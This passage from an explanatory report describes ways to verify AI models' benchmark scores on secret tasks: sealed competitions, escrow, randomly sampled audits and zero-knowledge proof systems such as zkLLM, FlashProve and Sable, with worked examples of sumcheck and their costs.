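Cruz and Aji propose to make a similar procedure a regular event, the LLM Olympiad. Anyone could propose tasks, and a small committee would choose among them and publish a hash of an encrypted archive containing the tasks and the scoring code. Participants would know the time limits, answer formats and scoring policy in advance, but not the kinds of task. They would have to submit a fixed version of their model before anyone outside the committee saw the tasks. The organisers would then run every model with the same software. Two to four weeks after announcing the results, they would publish the tasks and the code.

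Freezing the models before revealing the tasks makes it harder to choose a version that happens to suit the test. Cruz and Aji cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, that found companies had tried up to 27 private versions before releasing one. A company could still try 27 versions before an Olympiad, but it couldn't find out which did best on the sealed tasks. The organisers would also have to disclose any bug in the scoring code and rerun every submission after fixing it, so they couldn't correct only the errors that hurt a favoured entrant.

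The plan offers less assurance when a company keeps its model's weights and answers the questions over the internet. The organisers can ask some questions twice to look for changes in the model, but they can't detect every hidden tool or switch. Cruz and Aji would rank such entries separately. They haven't yet tested the plan and suggest starting with five to ten kinds of task and 100 to 500 questions of each.

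The invented company could also publish a hash and set a release date in advance, but it would be testing its own model. Its staff would know the tasks while training the model, and the company would have a reason to cancel the release if the tasks turned out to be embarrassing.

### Leaving the reveal to someone else

A company can make it harder to back out of a promised release by using escrow, in which a third party holds something and releases it under agreed conditions. In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed this for AI models. Each deployed version of a model would include a hash in its name. The developer would record the complete safety test inside a secure enclave, then place in escrow a copy of the system with the same hash as the deployed one. The developer would also have to say in advance when the copy would become public. One possible condition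 is that public models have overtaken the system on every risk the developer tracks. Outsiders could then check the hash and rerun the test, if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

Escrow would protect outsiders against a company that loses its files or changes its mind. The escrow agent can check the hash when it receives the copy, so the company can't deposit the wrong file unnoticed. Tang's condition also suits the safety reason for secrecy, because an old model adds little danger once more capable ones are public. But someone has to decide whether the condition has been met, and the company could dispute that for years. It might also want to keep its old weights secret for commercial reasons, and the escrow agent would be a target for theft.

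Putting the 200 tasks in escrow would be easier. The company could set a date three years away to publish them, when the code in the tasks might no longer be sensitive. That would be too late to affect a decision to release the model this year.

### Letting an auditor see a random sample

Some tasks can never be made public, for example because they contain customers' data. Publishing only the model's transcripts doesn't solve this problem, because they can reveal the tasks too. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project team that wanted to share its records of a test whose questions were restricted. The team had stored only hashes of its prompts, but a scan for leaked text still found 5,669 matches in 198 files because the model had repeated the questions while reasoning about them.

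Publishing a few examples that the company picks itself is also not enough. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test with private questions, plans to publish ten to twenty grammar examples per language that were never used for scoring. These show readers what the questions look like, but they can't reveal a fault in a scored question.

*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private testing, says that an auditor should ideally be able to check the quality of a private benchmark. The invented company could allow this by opening part of its commitment, as follows:

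1. The company builds a Merkle tree with 200 entries. Each contains a task, the model's transcript and answer, and the grader's verdict. It publishes the root and the number of entries.
2. The company and the auditor announce that they will open 30 tasks, and name a future public random number that will select them.
3. When the number appears, anyone can hash it together with each task number from 1 to 200. The 30 task numbers that give the smallest hashes form the sample.
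4. The company shows those 30 entries to the auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor checks them against the root, reads the tasks and reruns the grader.
5. The auditor publishes the number and type of flaws, but not the tasks.

The company has to publish the root before the random number appears. Otherwise it could put good tasks in the 30 places the auditor will check and fill the other 170 with anything. A public number also stops the auditor from choosing easy tasks as a favour to the company, or from asking for the tasks with the most valuable secrets.

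### What a sample of 30 can show

Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks are flawed and the auditor recognises every flaw it sees. The first task opened has a 180 in 200 chance of being sound. If it is, 179 sound tasks remain among the other 199, and so on. The chance that all 30 are sound is

```
(180/200) × (179/199) × ... × (151/171) ≈ 0.032
```

The auditor therefore has about a 97% chance of finding at least one flaw. On average it would find three.

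If only two tasks are flawed, the auditor misses both when they are among the 170 tasks that stay closed. The chance of this is (170/200) × (169/199), or about 72%, so the auditor finds a flaw only 28% of the time. The company would have to open 155 tasks to raise that to 95%.

| Flawed tasks among the 200 | Chance of finding one if 30 are opened | If 60 are opened | If 100 are opened |
|---|---|---|---|
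| 2 | 28% | 51% | 75% |
| 5 | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| 10 | 81% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Two flawed tasks can change the score by at most one percentage point, so missing them matters little unless the score is close to a threshold. But a clean sample of 30 doesn't rule out a larger error. If 17 tasks were flawed, the audit would miss all of them more than 5% of the time. If the model passed those 17 only because of the flaws, its real score would be 107 of 200, or 53.5%.

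An auditor worried about an inflated score could draw the sample only from the 124 tasks that the model passed. If two of those passes were undeserved, opening 30 would find at least one about 43% of the time. This sample would miss tasks wrongly marked as failed, which matter if the company has a reason to report a low score.

These figures also depend on the auditor's skill, because an answer buried in thousands of lines of logs is easy to overlook. If the auditor recognises each flaw only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls from 97% to about 80%.

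Each audit also shows some of the secret tasks to another outsider. Three independent draws of 30 tasks would reveal about 77 different ones, so the company may want to replace some of them after a few years.

### When the company refuses to open a task

An auditor can't tell whether a company that refuses to open a task has lost the salt, has a legal duty to keep the task secret or wants to hide a flaw. If the auditor skipped those tasks, a dishonest company could refuse to open every flawed task in the sample and pass. The rules should therefore count any refusal as a flaw. If the company refuses to open three of the 30, the auditor reports three flaws, which suggests about 20 in the whole set.

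The company may have good reasons to withhold some tasks, such as one that contains an unpatched security flaw. It should list them before the draw, so that it can't make this excuse after seeing which tasks are drawn. If it lists ten, a cautious reader can assume that all ten were undeserved passes and lower the score to 114 of 200, or 57%.

The rules should also cover a company that loses its files or never replies. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a way to check a language model's computations. The model's operator commits to a record of the computation, then proves randomly selected parts of it. The operator can prove the rest later only if it has kept the detailed record, but the system has no contract that requires the operator to keep it and no service that enforces a deadline. The invented company and its auditor would need to agree on how long to keep the files, how quickly to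 open them and what the auditor may publish if the company misses the deadline.

### Publishing questions with an incomplete answer key

Like Bricman's hashmarks, *CapBencher* lets evaluators publish questions without giving away the answers. Evaluators write each question to have several correct answers and publish only one, chosen at random. For example, an evaluator could ask how many files contain a bug and allow the model to add one to the count. If six files contain a bug, both 6 and 7 are correct. An answer key that lists 7 doesn't reveal whether the real count is 6 or 7.

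This also limits the expected score of a model that hasn't seen the answer key. With two correct answers per question, even a perfect model would match the published answer only half the time. On 200 questions, it would average 100 matches and reach 124 only about once in 2,000 tests, so a score that high would strongly suggest that the model had seen the answer key. This check can miss leaks in weaker models, though. If leaked answers raised a model's score from 30% to 45%, the score would still be below the 50% limit.

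According to *CapBencher*, the altered tests still rank models in the same order. The method wouldn't help the invented company keep its tasks secret, because it requires the questions to be public.

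## How does a zero-knowledge proof show that a model scored as claimed?

An auditor who opens 30 of the 200 tasks sees some of the hypothetical company's secrets and leaves the other 170 unread. A zero-knowledge proof could cover all 200 without revealing any of them. The company would turn the whole test into arithmetic and prove that the arithmetic is right, mostly by answering questions about it at random points. It would then publish the proof as a file that anyone could check with a program. Researchers have built systems that prove parts of such a claim.

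### The statement to prove

The company first has to state its claim so exactly that a program with all the data could check it. Let A be the model's architecture, meaning the list of operations that the model performs with its weights. Let c_W and c_D be the commitments to the weights and the tasks that the company published earlier. S and G are the scaffold and the grader, as before, with the architecture now added to S(A, W, t). The claim is:

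```
There exist weights W, tasks D = (t1, ..., t200) and salts such that
  (1) W and its salt open the commitment c_W
  (2) D and its salts open the commitment c_D
  (3) G(t1, S(A, W, t1)) + ... + G(t200, S(A, W, t200)) = 124

Public: A, S, G, c_W, c_D, the random seed, the 200 and the 124
Secret: W, D, the salts, the model's answers, the verdict on each task
```

Cryptographers call the secret data the witness. Without line 1, the company could use any model, and without line 2 it could invent 200 easy tasks on the day it made the proof. The company could also move the scaffold or the grader into the witness and publish only commitments to them, but outsiders would then know less about what a pass means.

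The company has to prove that it knows suitable weights and tasks, not just that they exist. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and far more possible inputs, so some set of weights that nobody has computed almost certainly matches c_W and passes all 200 tasks. Most systems for AI models therefore use a zk-SNARK, a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation, and "non-interactive" means that the company can publish one file instead of answering questions from each verifier.

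### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. If the model really passed 124 tasks, the company must be able to make a proof that the checking program accepts.

A proof system is sound if a dishonest prover almost always fails. Thaler, in *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs*, requires this even when the prover has unlimited computing power. A zk-SNARK's guarantee is slightly weaker because it holds only against provers with realistic computing power, which is why the name contains "argument" and not "proof". The company's hash commitments have the same limit. In *zkLLMPoT*, a design by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) for auditing secret language models, soundness prevents the model's developer from swapping in other weights, changing the declared architecture or claiming a value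 that the committed weights don't produce.

Zero knowledge is harder to define, because "reveals nothing else" could mean many things. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard definition, which uses an imaginary program called a simulator that receives only the public data. A proof is zero-knowledge if the simulator can produce records that no efficient test can tell apart from records of a verifier's real exchange with the company. The verifier then learns nothing about the tasks or weights from the exchange, because it could have made an equally good record alone.

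The definition doesn't cover what the statement itself reveals. Outsiders still learn the score, 124, and the architecture, which some companies also prefer to hide.

### From floating-point numbers to integers

A proof needs a computation with exactly one right result. But computers usually run models with floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. On an ordinary computer, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because there is no room for the last digit of 10¹⁶ + 1, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. In describing *Sable*, a proof system for language models, Solberg (2026) explains that the same model can give slightly different numbers depending on the software and on how many requests it handles at once. If this changes one word of the output, everything after it can change too.

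The usual solution is to multiply every number by a fixed scale and round the result to an integer. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an input of 1.20 becomes 120. Their product is 4,440, and dividing by 100 brings it back to the original scale as 44, with a remainder of 40. The company must also prove this rounding by showing that 4,440 = 44 × 100 + 40 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 99.

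Proof systems also do their arithmetic modulo a prime number p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Modulo 17, for example, 3 × 6 is 1, because 18 leaves a remainder of 1. If this wrapping goes unnoticed, a cheating company could replace a true result of 18 with 1 and still satisfy the equation. Liang and colleagues use a prime of about 2²⁵⁵, which is far larger than the values being computed. Solberg uses one of about 2³¹ because computers handle small numbers faster, but has to prove at every step that the values stay small enough. A single sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹.

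The proof then covers the integer version of the model, which differs slightly from the original. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available language model, agrees with the 16-bit floating-point version on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A difference of that size would be about three of the company's 200 tasks, and small differences have more chances to affect the result in long engineering tasks. The company should therefore run its test with the integer version from the start. If the ordinary version passes 124 tasks and the integer version passes 121, the company can prove only the score of 121.

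### A sumcheck by hand

Once the model is a list of additions and multiplications, the verifier needs a way to check them without repeating them all, which would take as long as running the model and would require the weights. Many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a long list of numbers has a certain sum, without the verifier adding them up.

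For example, the list 1, 2, 3, 4 can be represented by the polynomial f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, with all arithmetic modulo 17. When x and y are each 0 or 1, f gives the numbers in the list: f(0,0) = 1, f(0,1) = 2, f(1,0) = 3 and f(1,1) = 4. The protocol relies on the polynomial's values at other points, such as f(5,3).

1. The prover claims that the four values add up to 10.
2. The prover adds up f over y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. This gives (1 + 2x) + (2 + 2x) = 3 + 4x, which it sends to the verifier.
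3. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 7 = 10, as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 16, say 5, and sends it to the prover. At x = 5 the message gives 23, which is 6 modulo 17. The prover now has to show that f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 6.
4. The prover sends f(5, y) = 1 + 10 + y = 11 + y.
5. The verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23, which is 6. It picks another random number, say 3, and gets 11 + 3 = 14.
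6. The verifier calculates f(5,3) = 1 + 10 + 3 = 14 from the original polynomial. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Suppose a cheating prover claims that the sum is 11. If it sends the honest message 3 + 4x, the verifier adds the values at x = 0 and x = 1, gets 10, and rejects at once. So the prover needs a false message whose values add up to 11, such as 4 + 3x, which gives 4 + 7. The verifier then picks x = 5, where the false message equals 19, or 2 modulo 17, and the honest message equals 6. The prover must now defend another false claim, that f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 2. It sends 2y, which passes the check because 0 + 2 = 2. The verifier picks y = 3, where 2y is 6 but f(5,3) is 14, so it rejects.

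The prover could have escaped detection by luck. The false message 4 + 3x and the honest 3 + 4x are straight lines that agree only at x = 1. If the verifier had picked 1, the prover could have answered honestly from then on and passed. In the second round, the lines 2y and 11 + y agree only at y = 11. The prover's chance of escaping detection is therefore 1/17 + (16/17) × (1/17), or about 11.4%. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the general upper limit on this chance as the number of variables times the degree of the polynomial, divided by the size of the number system. In this example, the limit is 2 × 1/17, or about 11.8%.

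With a large prime, a false sum is very unlikely to pass by luck. The longest sumcheck in Liang and colleagues' design has 23 rounds and messages of degree at most 4, so the chance of passing a false sum is at most 92 in about 2²⁵⁵. Each extra round doubles the length of the list the protocol covers, so a list of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds.

### Matrix products as polynomial identities

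Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Sumcheck suits matrix multiplication well because each number in the result is a sum of products. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 4 and 1, the output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11.

Suppose one step of the model multiplies a matrix of inputs X by a matrix of weights W to get Y. As in the example with four numbers, each matrix has a polynomial that gives its entries when all the variables are 0 or 1, with the row and column numbers written in binary. The product is right if

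```
Y(u, v) = the sum, over every 0/1 setting of b, of X(u, b) × W(b, v)
```

for every row u and column v. The verifier doesn't check every entry. It picks random values for u and v that don't correspond to any row or column and checks the identity there. If even one entry of Y is wrong, the polynomial for Y differs from the correct one, and two different polynomials of this kind almost never agree at a random point. The right-hand side is a sum, so the prover can use sumcheck to prove it. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, b takes 4,096 = 2¹² settings, so the sumcheck has 12 rounds, although the matrix holds nearly 17 million weights.

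At the end, the verifier is left with claims about one value of X and one value of W. The inputs X came from the previous step of the model, so the prover justifies the first claim with another sumcheck for that step. The prover continues backwards from the model's output to the input text. At each step, Liang and colleagues' verifier checks that the claim passed back is exactly the one the prover justifies next. Without this check, the company could prove that it computed each layer correctly while using inputs that didn't come from the layer before.

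In the example with four numbers, the verifier could work out f(5,3) because it knew f. It can't check claims about W this way because the company's weights are secret. The company instead uses a polynomial commitment, which is a published value that fixes a table of numbers. The company can later prove the value of the table's polynomial at one point without showing the table.

An ordinary SHA-256 hash of the weights doesn't allow this. The company could still use one, but it would have to prove that it computed the hash correctly, which takes a great many additions and multiplications because SHA-256 shuffles individual bits. Publishing a suitable polynomial commitment alongside the ordinary hash on the first day would be easier. Liang and colleagues add random data to this commitment, like a salt, because rounded weights have only a few possible values.

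The sumcheck messages can also leak secrets. In the small example, the verifier can work out from the message 3 + 4x that the first two numbers add up to 3 and the last two to 7. Liang and colleagues' design hides this by adding a random polynomial to each message, and it uses a commitment to stop the prover from lying about that polynomial. Solberg's system omits this protection and is meant for models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

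### Lookup tables for everything else

Some steps of a model don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. Softmax, which a language model uses to decide how much attention to give each earlier word, requires exponentials, and other steps need square roots. *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system for language models, replaces these functions with tables that list the right output for every possible 16-bit input, each with 65,536 rows. The prover shows that every input-output pair in the run appears in the corresponding table.

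It can do this for all the pairs at once. The verifier picks a random number r, and each pair becomes the single number input + r × output. Suppose the run used the table entry a twice and the entry b once. For another random number β,

```
1/(β + a) + 1/(β + a) + 1/(β + b)  =  2/(β + a) + 1/(β + b)
```

The left side has one fraction for each use in the run, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover says the run used that entry. If the run contained a pair that isn't in the table, the sides would have only a tiny probability of agreeing, whatever counts the prover chose. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can prove them too.

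The method can fail when the prime p is small, because adding up p copies of the same fraction gives 0 modulo p. A false pair that appeared exactly p times would therefore add nothing to the left side. Solberg's prime is about two billion, and a run of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, so the system splits them into batches each smaller than p.

A single table of exponentials would be enormous if it covered every input precisely. Liang and colleagues avoid this by splitting each input into digits, which works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. To find e^(−47), for example, the prover can look up e^(−40) in one table and e^(−7) in another and multiply them, which takes two tables of ten rows instead of one with a hundred. The tables have to be public, because a company that could choose its own could replace softmax with a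 different function and prove that it had applied that function correctly.

### Replacing the verifier's random numbers

The protocol so far needs a verifier who sends random numbers at the right moments. This is impractical for a published score, because every reader would have to run the protocol separately with the company. Publishing the record of one run would not convince other readers, since the verifier could have told the company its numbers in advance.

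The protocol fails if the prover knows the random numbers in advance. If the prover in the small example knew that the first random number would be 5, it could claim a sum of 11 and send 13 + 2x. This passes the first check because the values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 13 and 15, which add up to 28, or 11 modulo 17. At x = 5, the false message gives 23, which is 6 modulo 17, the same value as the honest message gives. The prover could therefore answer truthfully from then on, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

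The Fiat–Shamir transformation solves this by taking the random numbers from a hash. The prover hashes the statement, the commitments and its first message, and uses the result as the first random number. It then adds its second message and hashes again to get the next. The prover has to fix each message before it learns the number used to test it, and changing the message produces an unrelated number. Anyone can recompute the hashes, so every reader can check the same proof file. *PAC to the Future* (2026) notes that zk-STARKs, a common family of proof systems, start as interactive protocols and are made non-interactive this way.

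But a cheating company can now try one false message after another in private until the hash gives a number that lets its proof pass. With arithmetic modulo 17, it would succeed after about nine attempts on average. Real systems make the chance of a false proof passing so small that this is hopeless. Solberg puts it at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, and Liang and colleagues calculate about 2⁻¹²⁷ for their system. The argument relies on the random oracle model, as salted commitments do.

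Some zk-SNARKs also depend on someone generating their public settings securely. *PAC to the Future* describes this step as a trusted setup, which can be slow and may rely on an outside party. Whoever runs the setup produces secret random numbers and must destroy them, because anyone who kept them could make false proofs. Other systems, including zk-STARKs, don't need this step.

### From one answer to an accuracy score

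In *zkCNN*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021) proved that a secret image-recognition model had produced a particular prediction. They used a version of sumcheck designed for convolutions, the operations that such models use to scan an image for patterns. For their largest model, VGG16, which has 15 million weights, the proof took 88.3 seconds to make and less than a tenth of a second to check. They also extended the method to prove a model's accuracy on a public set of images, using at most 20 images for VGG16. This proves a benchmark score, but with 20 images, each one changes the score by five percentage points.

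A year later, *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) addressed tests whose images are also secret. Several testers hold private data, and a developer convinces a user that its image model performs as claimed on all of it. The scheme combines a zk-SNARK with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data.

Both schemes work only for one type of image model. South and colleagues presented the first end-to-end system for proving evaluation results for almost any type of model. Their software, ezkl, reads a model in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and turns each operation into equations that the proof must satisfy. It produces a large proving key for the developer and a tiny verification key for everyone else. The developer then runs the model on the test at normal speed, saves the inputs and outputs, and makes the proofs afterwards. Each proof shows that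 weights with a certain hash turned a public input into the stated output.

They tried the system on small models, where the cost already rises steeply.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 0.7 MB |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image model | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
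| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.1 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (second half only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of weights, so nanoGPT takes about 20 times as long as an image generator with four times as many weights. A language model also needs a new proof for each token. At 46 minutes per token, a 500-token answer would take 16 days on one machine. Many machines could share the work, because the developer knows every token before the proving starts. Later systems are much faster.

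The security of ezkl relies on a trusted setup to which many people contributed random numbers. The setup is secure as long as at least one contributor destroyed their number.

South and colleagues consider several ways to turn hundreds of proofs into one published score. The simplest is to publish all the proofs with the model's outputs, so that readers can check each proof and calculate the accuracy themselves. Readers can also look for patterns the developer didn't report, such as a face recognition model doing much better on white men than on everyone else. But a competitor could train a copycat model on the outputs. Alternatively, the developer can make one more proof that checks all the others and reveals only the accuracy. This hides the outputs and any such patterns in them, and readers then have to trust or inspect the code that calculates the score.

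South and colleagues' system assumes that the test questions are public. They say that a developer could hide the questions as well, but that the result would then be "information-free in a vacuum". If the invented company proved a score of 62% on tasks that readers know nothing about, they couldn't tell whether 62% was impressive. South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of the secret test and using the same test for several models, so that the scores at least show progress. A developer could also use the hash to prove separate facts about the test, such as its size or range of subjects.

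### P⁴Bench and secret answers

*P⁴Bench*, a paper by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, proves something different. Its aim is to publish test problems without leaking the answers, so that the public needn't rely on the organiser of a private test.

In P⁴Bench, the problems are public and the answers stay secret. A model's provider collects the model's answer to a problem and makes a zk-SNARK showing that the answer is correct. Anyone can check the proof without learning the answer. For a problem q, the provider (the prover) proves roughly the statement "I know an answer a that passes the public check for q", where a is the witness.

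This works because the test uses problems whose answers are easy to check without an answer key. Some are Boolean satisfiability problems, which ask for true and false values that make a logical formula true. For "A or B, but not both", one answer is that A is true and B is false. Others are discrete logarithm problems, such as finding which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is the fourth power, because 3⁴ = 81 = 4 × 17 + 13. Large versions of both can be extremely hard to solve, but a proposed answer is still quick to check. The paper reports that the test distinguished the abilities of leading language models and that making and checking the proofs was practical.

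The statement being proved doesn't involve a model, however. The proof shows only that the provider knows a correct answer, which could have come from another model, a person or ordinary software. This gap is serious for these problems because a short program can almost instantly solve any discrete logarithm that a language model can work out in text. A provider that wanted a perfect score could run the program and prove every answer. Keeping the answers secret also gives limited protection, since anyone with such a program can solve the published problems and train a model on the results.

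*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) deals with leaks by generating new puzzles from random seeds, so neither the questions nor the answers need to stay secret. This might suit logic problems better than hiding the answers.

### Which part of the score each system proves

The company's score combines three claims: the committed model gave certain answers, the grader passed some of them, and the passes add up to 124. A system can prove one of these claims and leave the others to be taken on trust. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes verifiable inference, which covers a model's output on one input, from verifiable testing, which covers a committed model's score on a declared test.

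Solberg's system proves the model's run in unusual detail, including every token of a reply, the random choices between likely tokens and the point at which the model stops. It doesn't show whether the reply is right, but readers could grade the proved replies themselves if the tasks were public.

*Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes zk-nlp-scoring, a tool that calculates common measures of text quality inside a zk-STARK, so a verifier learns the score without seeing the model's outputs. According to its description, the tool proves that the score was calculated correctly on the claimed dataset. But a proof of the calculation alone doesn't show where the outputs came from. A company could write 200 good answers by hand and still prove a correct score for them.

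Liang and colleagues' design covers both the model's run and the total. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, then proves the model's total loss on those texts, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token. Loss is convenient because the model only has to read the text, without writing an answer for someone to grade, but it wouldn't show whether the invented company's model can fix a bug. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right size, and added up the times. They haven't reported a complete proof for a real model.

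| System | Run | Grading | Total | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, against public labels | Yes | Weights |
| South and colleagues, all proofs published | Yes | Left to readers | Left to readers | Weights |
| South and colleagues, accuracy only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weights and outputs |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, in the design | Loss only | Yes, in the design | Weights |
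| Solberg | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| zk-nlp-scoring | No | Yes | Yes | Outputs |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | Yes | Anyone can count the valid proofs | Answers |

These systems also don't prove that the company used the right tasks. *TRUCE*, the proposal for private testing, has a separate proof for this. The owner of a secret test gives auditors and model developers the same commitment to it. *TRUCE* then requires a zero-knowledge proof that the evaluation used the committed test, which corresponds to line 2 of the company's statement.

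Grading would be the hardest part for the company to prove. Comparing a model's answer with a label takes one step, but many of the company's tasks ask for working code, which the grader has to run. South and colleagues face this problem with HumanEval, a public set of programming exercises. They can prove that a model wrote certain code and let readers run it. To keep the code secret, the developer would also have to prove that it ran correctly and gave the right output, which they call much harder. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, such as RISC Zero or SP1, could help because it proves that an ordinary program ran correctly on secret data. If the grader is itself a language model, the company also has to prove that this model ran correctly.

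The scaffold adds another difficulty if it lets the model use outside tools. When the model searches the web, the pages come from other people's computers and can't be recomputed from the committed weights and tasks. The company can save the pages and include them in the witness, but the proof would show only how the model responded to the saved pages. The company could write a page containing the answer, save it as a search result, and still make a valid proof.

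## Which models can be proved today, and at what cost?

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 250,000 weights. By November 2026, one graphics processor (GPU) could prove about 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion weights. Proving still takes about 40 to 95 times as much computing as processing the same text with an ordinary copy of the model. Nobody has yet demonstrated proving on texts as long as those an AI agent processes while tracking down a hard bug.

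### zkLLM and why proofs are slow

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved a run of a model with 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of such systems, reports that this took 803 seconds for a text of 2,048 tokens on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. The proof was smaller than 200 kB. For a model with 7 billion weights, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

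These times are for one pass, which is a single run of a whole text through the model. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, but once the reply is finished, the prover can run the prompt and reply through the model together. This avoids the need for a new proof for each token, which South and colleagues had to make. zkLLM proves a single pass, and some later systems also prove that the model chose each token of the reply.

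Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are designed to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while a proof needs exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. When Solberg's system Sable proves a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-weight model, it commits to about 83 billion numbers besides the weights, or 20 million per token. For longer texts, these numbers no longer fit in the machine's memory, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates many of them when it needs them again.

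### FlashProve

Anthropic staff built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and Anthropic released it with its code on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider could use proofs of inference to commit to a model and then show that each response came from it. Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) mentions a use close to private benchmarking, in which an outside evaluator could confirm that the model it tests is the one the company serves to customers.

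Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model from Meta that anyone can download. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 17 billion. The work of proving depends mainly on those 17 billion, so a 400-billion-weight model that used all its weights for every token would take far longer to prove.

The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Each commitment is enough for about 16 million requests, after which the provider needs a new one to keep the weights hidden. Customers download 6.5 MB for the commitment and 18.8 MB for the proof of each 1,024-token request. Checking takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). It doesn't require a GPU or the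 weights.

FlashProve reaches its top practical speed by proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that on one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, FlashProve proves 17 tokens a second for a single request and 111 for a batch of 24. A batch of 64 is slightly faster but can fail on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Each batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes. That delay would annoy a customer waiting for a proof, but it wouldn't matter to the hypothetical company, which could make its proofs after the test.

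The only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds of GPU time for the same number. That is still 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The lower figure is an average, and the higher one comes from the heaviest load in Anthropic's tests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) specifies that the comparison is with the time vLLM takes to read a prompt. Models usually take longer to write a token than to read one, so the ratio would be lower for long replies.

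For the invented company, FlashProve's limits matter more than its speed. Solberg, who compares it with Sable, notes that it works on windows of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. By default, each proof shows only that the committed model, given the text in the window, ranks a certain token as the most likely to come next. Checking a 500-token answer this way would take 500 proofs, or about 77 minutes of GPU time if each took as long as a proof of a full window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than requiring each to be the most likely choice, so a cheating company has some freedom to replace tokens.

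FlashProve also covers only greedy output, where the model always writes the most likely token. Most AI services choose at random among several likely tokens, and FlashProve can't check those choices. It doesn't check where a reply ends either. If the company's model diagnoses a bug correctly but then rejects that diagnosis later in the reply, the company could cut the reply off before the rejection and still get a valid proof.

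Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and its choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the protocol's main guarantees, including soundness and zero knowledge, in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean to test the fast one against. The two agreed on every test proof, but the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match in every detail. Nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. A bug in that program couldn't get a false statement past a sound verifier, but it could reveal the weights. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress".

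### Sable

Solberg published Sable the same month. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory. At a public rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the shorter proof costs 6.4 cents and the longer one 28 cents. Sable also proves 4,096 tokens of two newer models, taking 122 seconds for Qwen3-32B and 85 seconds for the mixture of experts Qwen3-30B-A3B.

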